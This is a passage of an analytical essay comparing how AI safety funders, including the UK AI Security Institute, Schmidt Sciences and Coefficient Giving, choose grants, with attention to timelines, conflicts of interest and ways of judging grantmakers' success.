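Advisers and applicants are also hard to keep apart in a field this small. Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and one of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. People who advise on a programme's direction don't necessarily choose its grantees, and AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the sponsors' first review onwards. But a funder that excluded everyone with a link to its advisers might have to turn away some of the field's best-known researchers.

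### The timetable and the late money

AISI planned to tell applicants its decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025. The government published the list of awards on 19 February 2026, to coincide with an AI summit in India. Some grantees had already announced their awards. On 10 February the ELLIS Institute (2026) reported that three of its researchers had won two years of funding to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them.

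AISI may have told applicants privately before the three months were up and saved the announcement for the summit. The money available had also grown in the meantime, from about £15 million when the project started to £27 million by February, when AISI announced OpenAI, Microsoft and several other new partners.

The extra money probably had a large effect on how many shortlisted projects were funded. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, and the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, or a third of the shortlist instead of 59%. This estimate is rough because the totals may include computing credits as well as cash. Still, it suggests that the high pass rate at the final stage owed as much to new donors as to the quality of the coached proposals.

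A funder with a shortlist of proposals that experts have already reviewed can put new money to use without running another competition. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI gave this as one reason for choosing AISI to distribute its money.

### Whether the co-funders influenced the selection

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund. It said its money would neither create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", and would only increase the number of vetted projects AISI could fund in that round.

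The timing makes this plausible, because OpenAI announced its grant after experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals. But this is OpenAI's own account, and AISI's rules would have allowed OpenAI a larger role, since each co-funder could score applications by its own criteria. In Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, by contrast, NSF's philanthropic partners could only observe.

OpenAI's assurance also covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had joined the coalition by the time the call opened, and they too have a commercial interest in AI. A company that can choose which projects to support could affect the portfolio without changing anyone's score. It might pass over a project that was likely to expose faults in its models, or favour one that would save it some research. The best safeguard would be a public record of which funders scored each project and which paid for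 it.

It also makes sense to let co-funders apply their own criteria, because the coalition included charities, government bodies and venture investors, which can't all pay for the same things. Companies that applied could receive investment in return for equity, while universities and nonprofits received grants. An investor has to ask whether a company could make money, which is not one of AISI's five criteria. Separate scoring lets one call serve all of these funders, though it makes it harder for applicants to know why their proposals succeeded or failed.

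OpenAI itself argued that the field needs independent teams to explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, in case today's dominant methods stop working as AI advances. This is a reason to let others choose the projects, because the companies would probably fund fewer ideas of this kind.

### The Challenge Fund

AISI had already used a similar process on a smaller scale. According to the UK government, it launched the £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025 for research on AI security problems such as misuse and failures in critical systems. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could cover at least 25 projects. AISI's *Grants* describes the same two-stage process, including help from a Research Sponsor.

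The main difference was that AISI worked to a single deadline in the Alignment Project but timed each Challenge Fund decision from the date of the application. For the Challenge Fund, it allowed two to four weeks for the first review, typically two weeks with a sponsor, and up to four more weeks for the decision. The total of about eight to ten weeks is the same as AISI planned for the Alignment Project.

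Researchers with an urgent idea benefit from being able to apply when they are ready. But the funder then has trouble comparing proposals that arrive months apart, and funding a good proposal in April may leave too little money for a better one in July. A single deadline let AISI compare all the proposals before committing any money, but it also had to read more than 800 of them at once. AISI says the Challenge Fund drew just over a hundred applications in its first three months.

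The Challenge Fund also required applicants to propose research that would not happen without the grant, a condition that was not among the Alignment Project's five criteria. The condition makes sense for any funder, since paying for work that would have gone ahead anyway achieves little. But it is hard to check, because every applicant has a reason to say the project depends on the money.

AISI used the smaller programme, the Challenge Fund, to fix some practical problems. It had planned to pay grantees only when they finished their projects, which would have been difficult for small organisations. After feedback from applicants, it switched to monthly payments for work already done and published clearer guidance on costs. A few months later it ran the Alignment Project on the same terms and encouraged rejected Challenge Fund applicants to apply.

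AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, selected 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and society from AI-related risks.

### The missing second round

When the government announced the awards in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. In March, AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave summer 2026 as the expected date. By August, AISI no longer expected to run a second round that year, and it does not appear to have opened a new call by early December.

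AISI's alignment team had meanwhile lost some of its leading members. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the team had joined with Timaeus, an alignment theory group, to start a nonprofit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Its founders include Irving and two others from the AISI team, and more of their colleagues are joining them.

The departures may not explain the missing round, since governments also drop programmes because of money or changing priorities. But they do show that the design depends on people who are hard to replace. If an NSF panellist drops out, the programme officer can look for a replacement at any university. AISI needs people who can write a research agenda, judge hundreds of short proposals and then spend weeks improving the best ones. Few people in the world can do all three in alignment, and many of them could also be doing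 the research themselves.

Resolution hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, about three to four times the size of the Alignment Project. Its founders argue that theorists make faster progress when they work closely together than when they work in separate organisations that share ideas every six months. This argument, which is part of a pitch for funding, counts against dividing the money among 60 projects in eight countries. The founders concede that Resolution may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting people whom other new groups need. They may eventually make grants to other organisations.

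## The case for staff judgment informed by reviewers, as at Schmidt Sciences

AISI had a separate panel judge the finished proposals. At Schmidt Sciences, staff judge proposals alongside external reviewers, using the foundation's own research agenda. The foundation does not publish a formula for turning the reviewers' opinions into awards.

The argument for this arrangement is that judging a proposal and choosing a portfolio are different jobs. An outside reviewer who reads six proposals can judge which is the most rigorous but, unlike staff, may not know that the foundation already funds two projects like it. Staff who are free to depart from the reviewers' ranking can also back an ambitious project that some reviewers doubt.

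Private funders of AI safety research have used outside reviewers since at least 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran the field's first large grant competition. Elon Musk provided most of the money, and Open Philanthropy added some. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 won a total of roughly $7 million. The institute modelled its process on the confidential peer review of US science agencies, which made sense because a small nonprofit could hardly have judged proposals in computer science, law and economics with its own staff.

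Schmidt Sciences has less need to defer to outsiders. The head of its AI safety programme has an Oxford doctorate in the subject and used to be research director of a London centre for AI safety researchers, according to the Schmidt Sciences profile *James Fox*.

### The 2026 call

The foundation's largest call so far, Science of Trustworthy AI, opened on 18 February 2026, according to Granted AI's *Science of Trustworthy AI RFP*, a listing on a grant-search site. It closed on 17 May. The agenda behind it has three aims. The first is to explain and forecast misalignment, especially why a model that behaves well in training can pursue the wrong goal when conditions change. The second is to develop better measurements, and interventions that change what a model learns and not only what it outputs. The third is to find ways to oversee AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and deal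 with risks that arise when several systems interact.

Schmidt Sciences breaks these aims into dozens of questions. One is when training causes a model to replace the intended goal with a convenient stand-in, such as "passing evals" for "being safe". Schmidt Sciences tells applicants that their proposals don't have to match a question word for word, and a proposal on a different question can still succeed if it serves the same scientific purpose.

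Applicants could ask for up to $1 million in Tier 1, or $1 million to $5 million or more in Tier 2, for projects lasting one to three years. They could apply to both tiers and submit several proposals to each. Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in Tier 2 proposals that would "change what the field believes is possible".

The foundation lists six considerations for both tiers: whether a proposal fits the agenda, is scientifically rigorous, has a large potential impact, is feasible within its budget and timetable, comes from a suitable team, and is worth its cost. Most of these resemble NSF's published criteria. The main difference is that applicants must also argue plausibly that their work would meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI (the most capable systems). A proposal with no bearing on those risks could therefore do well on intellectual merit at NSF but still be turned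 down by the foundation.

Schmidt Sciences gives no weights for the six considerations and introduces them with the word "include", so staff may consider others. This makes it easier to rescue a flawed proposal. AISI requires a proposal to pass every criterion, so an inflated budget could be enough to reject it, whereas Schmidt's staff could ask for a cheaper version of an idea they like. But rejected applicants can't point to a rule that the foundation misapplied.

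It is also unclear what the foundation means by a "higher bar" for Tier 2. Staff could demand a larger potential impact in return for more money, which would favour ambitious projects, or more certainty that the plan will work, which would favour cautious ones. A $4 million budget gives reviewers a good reason to be cautious. The one specific rule for Tier 2 gives priority to projects that are demonstrably a main focus for the lead researcher, which should count against well-known professors who put their names on proposals but leave the work to others.

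Schmidt Sciences also published four common reasons why proposals are not competitive. Some proposals have no core focus, and some describe vague methods ("we will explore…") instead of experiments and baselines. Others do not explain what people would learn if the project failed, or propose tools, benchmarks or evaluations without a credible argument that these are valid.

Suppose an applicant proposes to test whether a model deceives people by counting its false answers to factual questions. The test lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it claims to, because a model can answer falsely out of ignorance. It may also lack predictive validity, if models that pass it go on to mislead users during long tasks. Even a valid test can stop working under optimisation pressure, when developers train their models to do well on it and scores rise without any gain in honesty.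 A strong proposal would address all three problems.

The list gives every applicant some feedback in advance, which is useful because the foundation may have little time to comment on individual rejections. It also shows that "holistic" assessment can be specific, since the foundation can describe the usual reasons for rejection without promising to fund every proposal that avoids them.

Schmidt Sciences said it would notify applicants in summer 2026. But on 18 September the programme's main page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, still listed only 47 projects, all from two earlier rounds, and the foundation does not appear to have announced the 2026 awards since. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether it found the ambitious Tier 2 projects it wanted.

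### What staff can do that reviewers can't

For its third aim, the foundation is considering grouping separate projects to speed up experiments on overseeing superhuman systems. Suppose one team wants to test debate between AI systems, another wants to use weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and a third wants to break hard tasks into steps that people can check. All three projects could succeed, but their results might not be comparable. Staff could ask the teams to use the same tasks and models, which a panel that scores proposals one by one cannot do.

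Grouping the three plans moves the foundation towards active grantmaking, because staff would design part of the research. The reviewers would have assessed the original plans, but perhaps not the combined one.

Staff can also consider what other funders are doing. In its first agenda, *SAFE-AI* (2024), Schmidt Sciences declined to fund conventional formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. It doubted that the method could yet establish interesting safety properties of the largest language models, and it also noted that ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, already planned to fund such work. A panel that judged proposals purely on merit might have duplicated ARIA's funding.

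The agenda still influences what gets funded, even when staff say they want an open field. In a 2025 call on reasoning models, the foundation gave "chain-of-thought faithfulness" as an example topic, meaning whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it reached its answer. The foundation also said its examples were not meant to direct anyone's thinking. Of the 20 projects from that round on the programme's page, three have "faithfulness" in their titles, and two more are about whether people can read or monitor a model's reasoning. This could be a coherent portfolio or a sign that applicants copied the example. The topic was important either way, so the concentration is not in itself a mistake.

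There is some evidence that staff do not fund only people who share their view of the danger. The first grantees included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers to warn about advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan, whom Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) describes as the author of "AI Snake Oil".

Private funders also have fewer rules to follow than public agencies. Schmidt Sciences, unlike AI Forge, accepts applicants from any country, and it can offer computing power, software engineers and credits for commercial models as well as money. But it caps indirect costs, the share a university takes for buildings and administration, at 10%, which may put off institutions that normally charge more.

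### How the programme has changed

Schmidt Sciences has changed its priorities quickly. In September 2024, it wanted basic science on how to test language models, because benchmarks were going out of date quickly and few had a clear scientific basis. It ruled out research on catastrophic risk, including dangerous cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. It also ruled out new methods for making models safer, such as better fine-tuning. Seventeen months later, it was asking for interventions that change a model's goals and for ways to control systems that nobody can fully check.

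| Call | Main subject | Size of award | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, announced February 2025 | Testing and evaluating language models | About $370,000 on average | 27 projects, $10m |
| Inference-time compute, 2025 | Safety of reasoning models | Up to $500,000 | 20 projects listed |
| Science of Trustworthy AI, 2026 | Misalignment, measurement and oversight | Up to $1m, or $1m to $5m or more | No awards listed by 18 September |
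| Multi-agent safety, 2026 (joint call) | Interacting AI agents with different owners | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1m | Decisions due in autumn |

The smallest Tier 2 award in 2026 would be twice the largest award of the 2025 round, and a single $5 million project would cost half as much as the whole first round. Larger grants can pay for experiments that a university group could not otherwise afford, but they also make each staff mistake more expensive and leave money for fewer teams.

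The selection process changed as well. Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) began with an expression of interest of up to 500 words, and its criteria included novelty and the applicant's track record. Neither appears by name among the six considerations in 2026, which refer to the team's relevant expertise and the time it will commit. On paper, this change helps newcomers, who may have the skills without the publications, and careful work that confirms an earlier result. The wording doesn't show whether staff judged applicants any differently.

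Staff may have treated the foundation's exclusions as loosely as its topics. The first-round projects include "Formal Verification of Software" and "Benchmarks for AI Agents and Cybersecurity", although the 2024 agenda excluded conventional formal verification and research on cyber capabilities. The titles may be misleading, since proving that software works is different from proving that a language model is safe. If staff did make exceptions for good ideas, they used the flexibility this model is meant to allow, but they were also unfair to researchers who read the exclusions and decided not to apply.

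### Five funders and one pool of proposals

In the summer of 2026, Schmidt Sciences ran a joint call with the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, ARIA and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes the call's subject as the risks that arise when AI agents working for different people or companies interact. Agents might collude, for example, or a failure might spread from one to the next, even if each agent is safe on its own. The call's scope combines theories from three papers, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation.

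Most of the criteria repeat those of Science of Trustworthy AI. The main addition is "philanthropic fit", which requires applicants to show that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. A company that runs a hundred agents in its own warehouse has a strong reason to keep them out of each other's way, so a charity need not pay for that. But a method for detecting collusion between rival companies' agents would benefit everyone, including companies that contributed nothing, so each may wait for another to pay.

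AISI's Challenge Fund had a similar condition, that the research would not happen without the grant. Philanthropic fit is easier to assess, because it depends on an industry's incentives rather than on what one applicant would do without the money. Funders can still misjudge it, because a problem that companies ignore in 2026 may start to hurt their business by 2028, and then they will solve it themselves. Google's staff probably know better than most reviewers which problems the industry will deal with, but Google would also benefit if charities paid for safety research that it would otherwise have to do itself.

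Schmidt Sciences manages the call's operations, and the Cooperative AI Foundation says the funders will consider applications jointly. The "party or parties" that fund a project may then add their own conditions to the award documents. This wording suggests that one funder can back a project without the other four. The call does not explain who reads the proposals first, whether a funder can block a project that another likes, or what happens when two funders want the same project.

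These details could matter more than the criteria. Suppose an unusual proposal has a 20% chance of appealing to each of the five funders, independently. Its chance of being funded is about 67% if any one of them can fund it, but about 0.03% if all five have to agree. The funders' opinions will overlap, which narrows the gap, and the wording of the call suggests that any one funder can fund a proposal. If so, the joint pool works somewhat like a champion rule, with a whole organisation as the champion.

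Applicants write one proposal instead of the five they might have written, and the funders can see where their interests overlap before they commit any money. But with a single pool, a mistake at the first reading could make an applicant lose five chances at once.

### Selection after the award

Schmidt Sciences funds large multi-year projects as a series of one-year gifts or grants, and it warns that later years "are not assured". Renewal depends, "among other factors", on the team's progress towards the goals in its proposal, as described in a yearly report on its work and spending. The foundation does not mention outside reviewers at this stage, so staff may have more influence over renewals than over the original awards.

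Yearly renewal lets a funder take risks on more projects with the same budget. Suppose a foundation has $30 million and each project costs $1 million a year for three years. If it commits all the money at the start, it can fund ten projects. If it expects to stop half of its projects after the first year, the average cost falls to $2 million, and it can start 15. A funder that can't tell in advance which ideas will work therefore has a reason to try more of them and reassess them after a year.

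For that to help, a year has to be long enough to tell a failing project from a slow one. It may be enough for a team that builds a test and runs it on existing models, but a theorist may have nothing to show after 12 months even if the work is going well. Researchers who know they must report progress against their goals may also choose goals they are sure to reach, which would defeat the purpose of a call for ambitious proposals.

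Hiring is also hard when funding may stop. A doctoral student needs several years of support, and some universities require the full sum before they will advertise a postdoctoral job. The foundation says it can pay for such posts several years in advance where a university or local law requires it, but it must see evidence of the requirement. Researchers at institutions without such a rule must bear the uncertainty themselves or pass it on to their staff.

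### What outsiders can't check

Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists the people it supports and the programme that funds each one. It omits grant sizes, reviewers' names and scores, and the number of rejected applicants. Recipients sometimes publish some of these details. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports that Aylin Caliskan, of the University of Washington, won $300,000 from the 2025 round to study whether language models reason towards conclusions they favour.

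Schmidt Sciences funded 27 projects in its first round but did not release the number of applications, so outsiders cannot work out how selective the programme is. The Future of Life Institute in 2015 and AISI in 2026 both released enough information to calculate a success rate.

Without scores, no one can tell from the published awards whether staff nearly always follow the external reviewers' advice or often overrule it. It is also impossible to check whether Tier 2 projects meet a higher standard, or whether the proposals that reviewers liked best produced the best research.

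Conflicts of interest are even harder to assess. Granted AI's *AI Safety Fundamental Research* reproduces what seems to be an earlier version of the programme's page. It lists an advisory board that included a member of OpenAI's technical staff, an Open Philanthropy programme officer and the manager of another AI safety fund. The copy omits their names and whether they helped to choose grants, and the version of 18 September has no such list. If they helped, the foundation gained well-informed advice, but its judgement was less independent of the field's other funders than it appears. OpenAI also supplied credits for its models in the first two rounds, and one first-round grantee, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board.

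None of this is evidence of favouritism, and a foundation has good reasons to keep some of it private. Reviewers may be franker if applicants can't identify them. In a field this small, publishing the scores of rejected proposals could embarrass applicants whom their peers would recognise. Without identifying reviewers or rejected applicants, Schmidt Sciences could still publish the number of applications in each tier, the size of each award and how often staff departed from the reviewers' advice.

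## The case for leaving the judgment to one grantmaker

Schmidt Sciences asks reviewers for advice but lets its staff depart from it. At Coefficient Giving, one employee can investigate and recommend a proposal that no outside reviewer has read. The main argument for working this way is that the best grants often look unwise at the time, so a funder that waits for several experts to agree will miss some of them.

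### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of Open Philanthropy, made this argument in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving". He compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, so he thought a funder should value them equally. He was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

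Karnofsky's examples were the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, who was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He thought other funders had neglected the pill research because it was so controversial.

Karnofsky concluded that as few people as possible should set strategy and make decisions. He thought people with very different perspectives could usually compromise on something defensible, but were unlikely to arrive at something extraordinary that way. A grantmaker may support an unusual idea because of years of reading and conversation that they can't fully pass on to a committee. He wanted staff to consult experts and, when the experts disagreed, to be willing to side with some of them. He considered it a bad sign if no expert agreed with the staff.

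He also did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. Staff who must defend their grants in public may avoid those whose merits are hard to explain. Open Philanthropy therefore had its investigators write for their colleagues, and other staff prepared a public version after the decision-makers approved the basic idea.

Karnofsky's position on conflicts of interest is harder to accept. A specialist in a small field will be friends with many of the best applicants and advisers, and Karnofsky said some of the people whose opinions he valued most were his friends. He wanted staff to disclose these ties and look hard for opposing views, but they could still recommend a grant that their friends supported and outsiders did not. Coefficient Giving now requires each investigator to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might cause a conflict.

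The whole argument faces a difficulty because most ideas that look unwise are bad. Suppose five of every 100 unconventional proposals would turn out to be hits. A grantmaker who recognises four of the five, but also likes 19 of the other 95, will fund 23 proposals and get four hits. That rate of about 17% is more than three times what choosing at random would achieve. If the grantmaker instead likes 38 of the 95, the rate falls below 10%. The case for discretion therefore depends on how well the particular grantmaker can tell good ideas from bad ones.

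Coefficient Giving has become somewhat more cautious since 2016. In *Hits-Based Giving*, its current statement of the approach, it says it suspects its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to prefer a safer grant. It also won't fund a project if staff aren't sure what success would look like.

### One grant from proposal to approval

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) is Julian Hazell's account of his two and a half years making AI governance grants at Coefficient. He wrote it to persuade more people to become grantmakers.

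Suppose three engineers ask for $800,000 over two years to test whether outsiders can turn AI agents against their owners, and to run a seminar series. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out the usual stages. An investigator first talks to the engineers and writes a short note for senior colleagues, who decide whether the idea deserves more time and which questions matter most. The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicants' time. Because applicants may slant what they say, the investigator also talks to people who have worked with them.

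The investigator can change the proposal as well as assess it. In this case, the investigator might ask the engineers to drop the seminars, double their spending on computing power and hire a project manager, and might make the second year's money conditional on a working test. Hazell mentions all these kinds of change and says it is a misconception that grantmakers mostly accept or reject what they receive.

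The investigator then sends a written case to a senior colleague, who may never have met the engineers. Coefficient Giving says that more than 99.5% of grants approved at this stage have received funding. After the money arrives, the investigator usually checks on progress about every six months.

Coefficient's investigator both reshapes the proposal and argues for it, unlike AISI's Research Sponsors, who had no seat on the panel. The approver therefore hears about the project mainly from someone who has spent weeks improving it and probably wants it to go ahead.

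### How far it is one person's decision

In 2016, Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, Open Philanthropy's president, both had to approve every grant the organization recommended. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

Approving a grant takes two people, but the investigator can often refuse one alone, because they ask for approval only when the case seems strong. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looked for whatever information might lead him to say no the fastest. This spares applicants a long wait for bad news. It also means senior staff see the investigator's mistaken recommendations but have little chance to notice mistaken refusals.

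The approver, too, is only a partly independent check on recommendations, because he or she can test whether the argument is coherent but has to take much of the evidence on trust. Hazell says a grant that seems obviously good to a specialist may not seem so to a chief executive with many other responsibilities, and that arguing for such grants internally is a big part of the job. Donors restrict the grantmaker more firmly, since some refuse to fund whole categories of work. Hazell says this was not a major problem for him but that he knows others who found it much worse.

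The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports AI safety and related work, shares the decision among several managers. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same method at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose team previously made grants through the LTFF. One manager investigates the application, writes an assessment and gives a score from −5 to +5. The other managers can then read the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score passes a threshold, which ARM Fund expects to set between 2.5 and 3.

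If the investigator gives an application 5 and two colleagues give it 1, the average is about 2.3 and the application fails. An application with one strong supporter can therefore be rejected, which Karnofsky wanted to avoid. The colleagues read the investigator's assessment before scoring, which probably brings their scores closer to the investigator's.

Manifund's regrantors come closer to deciding alone. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 of them had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million by June 2026, an average of about $15,000 per grant. One grant put $502 towards a researcher's conference travel, almost certainly less than a review panel would have cost. Many regrantors publish their reasons beside the grant, so outsiders can judge those reasons.

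Even regrantors draw on one another's judgement. Joel Becker, who gave $150,000 to an early-stage safety group in Sydney, wrote that colleagues had influenced his view of it extremely heavily. In February 2026 five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. They could read each other's comments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate reviews would be.

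At ARIA, the UK research agency, a programme director designs a research programme around a thesis and then looks for teams to carry it out, so the director has done much of the selecting before anyone applies.

### Projects that nobody has proposed

A grantmaker can notice that an important project doesn't exist and ask someone to start it, while a panel can only choose among the applications it receives. Hazell quotes Jake Mendel, who works on technical safety grants at Coefficient, as saying he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. His methods include writing calls that describe the projects he wants and pitching ideas to promising researchers.

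Hazell did this with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. He had noticed that fellowships and other training programmes had a good record in AI safety, and he suggested that the institute run one on practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, according to 80,000 Hours, but his advice and a grant from Coefficient persuaded it to go ahead.

Sometimes the grantmaker has to find a founder as well. In the recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff describe identifying a critical gap, headhunting someone to fill it and helping that person set up the project quickly. The sums can be very large. Coefficient recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, the alignment group led by Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist. That is more than four times the whole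 first round of AISI's Alignment Project.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, warns in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) against a funder treating researchers as contractors for its own plans. He wants staff to take responsibility for whole problems without assuming that they know more than the grantees. This is hard because the funder controls the money. 80,000 Hours notes that applicants may go to great lengths to follow a grantmaker's suggestion even when the grantmaker doesn't feel strongly about it. Because Coefficient provides most of the field's private funding, mistakes by its staff about what the field needs can affect a large share of the research.

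Active grantmaking also takes time away from reading applications. Hazell regularly saw proposals that plausibly deserved funding get rejected or delayed because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Coefficient has since paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff for active grantmaking. This may lead to better projects, but it is bad for researchers the grantmakers don't already know, because the open call was their simplest way to seek funding.

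### Time to a decision

Speed matters most when the applicant has another offer. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and received seed funding to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks the grant would probably not have happened if Coefficient had moved more slowly.

The table compares the timelines funders publish with the dates they acted. The dates for AISI and Schmidt Sciences are from the calls described earlier.

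| Funder and type of grant | Published target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, typical grant | One to three months to investigate, then often one to two weeks to approve | One $10m grant approved 12 days after the first conversation |
| Coefficient, 2026 biosecurity call | About seven weeks for a first reply, then one to two months to investigate | No date published |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | Eight to ten weeks after the deadline | First grantee announcement five months after the deadline; full list nine days later |
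| Schmidt Sciences, Trustworthy AI | "Summer 2026", after a May deadline | No awards listed four months after the deadline |

The 12-day grant went to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to help set up an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. In another case, Coefficient Giving went from proposal to approval in three days. Coefficient chose these examples to show how fast it can be, so they are weak evidence of how long an ordinary applicant waits.

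Coefficient Giving ran the biosecurity call as an open competition, with a deadline of 11 May, and aimed to reply by the end of June. A successful applicant could expect to wait between 11 and 16 weeks in all, which is longer than AISI planned to take with a panel. In its *Request for Proposals* for a smaller call on testing AI capabilities, Open Philanthropy said it would read first-stage applications as they arrived and try to answer them within two weeks. Much of the speed of discretionary grantmaking therefore seems to come from handling proposals one at a time, which a funder with outside reviewers could also do.

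Grantees also wait for payment after approval. In 2024, the median US nonprofit received its money from Coefficient Giving 22 days after formal approval, while the median university outside the US waited 76 days.

### What the MATS grant can show

Coefficient's best-known early success in AI safety is MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers. Berger writes in his 2025 letter that Coefficient made its first grant to the project that became MATS in 2019. The grant was for $250,000, and the project was then a side project of some students linked to a Stanford group on existential risks. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, admits 4% to 7% of applicants and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Hazell also cites this history as evidence that grantmaking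 works.

The published grant records don't quite fit this account. The earliest grants that name MATS appear to be three that Open Philanthropy recommended in November 2021, totalling $195,000 for a two-month programme. Open Philanthropy had also recommended a grant of exactly $250,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the nonprofit through which it later funded MATS, but that money was for engineers to work with a different Berkeley research centre. Berger may be thinking of another grant or have the date wrong. The discrepancy weakens the example, but it still holds because the early support was small and the programme grew enormously.

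Coefficient's share of the credit is harder to judge. The team behind ARM Fund also backed MATS early, after the programme's first run, and counts it among its own successes. If MATS could have survived on either funder's money, neither grant was decisive, even if both funders describe their grants accurately. MATS is also so selective that some of its alumni would probably have gone into safety research without it. Berger discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December.

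Even a perfectly documented success can't show how often a grantmaker succeeds. A funder that made ten speculative grants and one that made 300 could each describe three brilliant ones. In a footnote to his 2016 essay, Karnofsky acknowledged that survivorship bias might affect his historical examples, but replied that they did not come from a huge pool, because each donor would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. That is a reasonable defence of the history, but it doesn't help with MATS, since Coefficient made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025 alone.

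Coefficient Giving does publish some disappointments, including its funding for gene drives against malaria, which has not yet saved lives, and its support for pandemic policy advocacy, most of which did not lead to the proposed spending. None of the disappointments it names is an AI safety grant. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours privately that they regret certain grants, including some for advocacy that caused a political backlash and for poor research that discredited a promising approach.

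A better test would start with the forecasts Coefficient's investigators already make of a grant's odds of success, since they also track the results. If they gave 40 grants a 30% chance each, about 12 should succeed, and if only five did, they were probably overconfident. Forecasts of rare hits are harder to test, because a grantmaker who makes 40 grants, each with a true 5% chance of becoming a hit, has a 13% chance of getting none. Coefficient would have to pool forecasts from many grantmakers and include smaller goals, such as finishing an experiment or hiring a team.

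Forecasts about funded projects still don't show whether a grantmaker refused good ideas. To find out, a funder would have to follow rejected applicants for several years and record who found money elsewhere and what they achieved. If the refused projects that went ahead did as well as the funded ones, the grantmaker's judgement added little. Funds that score applications could also compare projects just above the funding threshold with those just below it. The two groups should have been similar at the start, so later differences would give some idea of what the grants themselves achieved.

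### A critic's case for written scores

Jason Green-Lowe published a detailed criticism of discretionary grantmaking in June 2025. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had sought money from Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It didn't get the support it needed and shut down. He criticized grants for AI governance in particular, and wanted funders to move money from academic-style research to political advocacy like his own.

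He first argues that these funders don't score applications against written criteria. Open Philanthropy listed six considerations for governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but told applicants that it assessed them "holistically". Its rejection letter to Green-Lowe contained no scores and, by his reading, addressed at most three of the six. Longview wrote that its donors couldn't fund every promising opportunity, and the LTFF sent a standard refusal.

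These letters are weaker evidence than he suggests, because a funder can analyse a proposal carefully and still send a short refusal. Since 2017, Open Philanthropy has had a template for the internal write-ups on its grants. Its letter to Green-Lowe also gave some real reasons, including doubts about his group's political skills and its record in lobbying. AISI, which used a panel, gave most of its rejected applicants even less explanation. But people who know the work well partly confirm his point. 80,000 Hours says AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on some mix of personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants.

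The second premise is that the people making these decisions have little grantmaking experience elsewhere. Green-Lowe looked up the AI safety grantmakers at the five funders and found none who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He relied on LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies, which can miss things, and asked readers to correct him. He offers no evidence that experienced grantmakers from other fields choose better AI safety projects, which limits how much the finding matters.

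Third, he argues that grantmakers can't learn from their results. Someone who funds malaria prevention can see whether infection rates fall, but someone who funds a paper on AI policy can count its citations without knowing whether it made a catastrophe less likely. This is probably the strongest of his premises, though it applies less to technical research, where a funder can at least see whether an experiment worked.

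He concludes that grantmakers fund what appeals to them, and that people with a research background tend to prefer research. As a remedy, he proposes a system like the one he helped run for five years in competitions for homelessness services. Applicants earned a set number of points for each result, such as helping clients get health insurance, and independent judges scored whatever the organisers couldn't measure. He would let an AI safety grantmaker overrule the total, as long as they explained why in writing.

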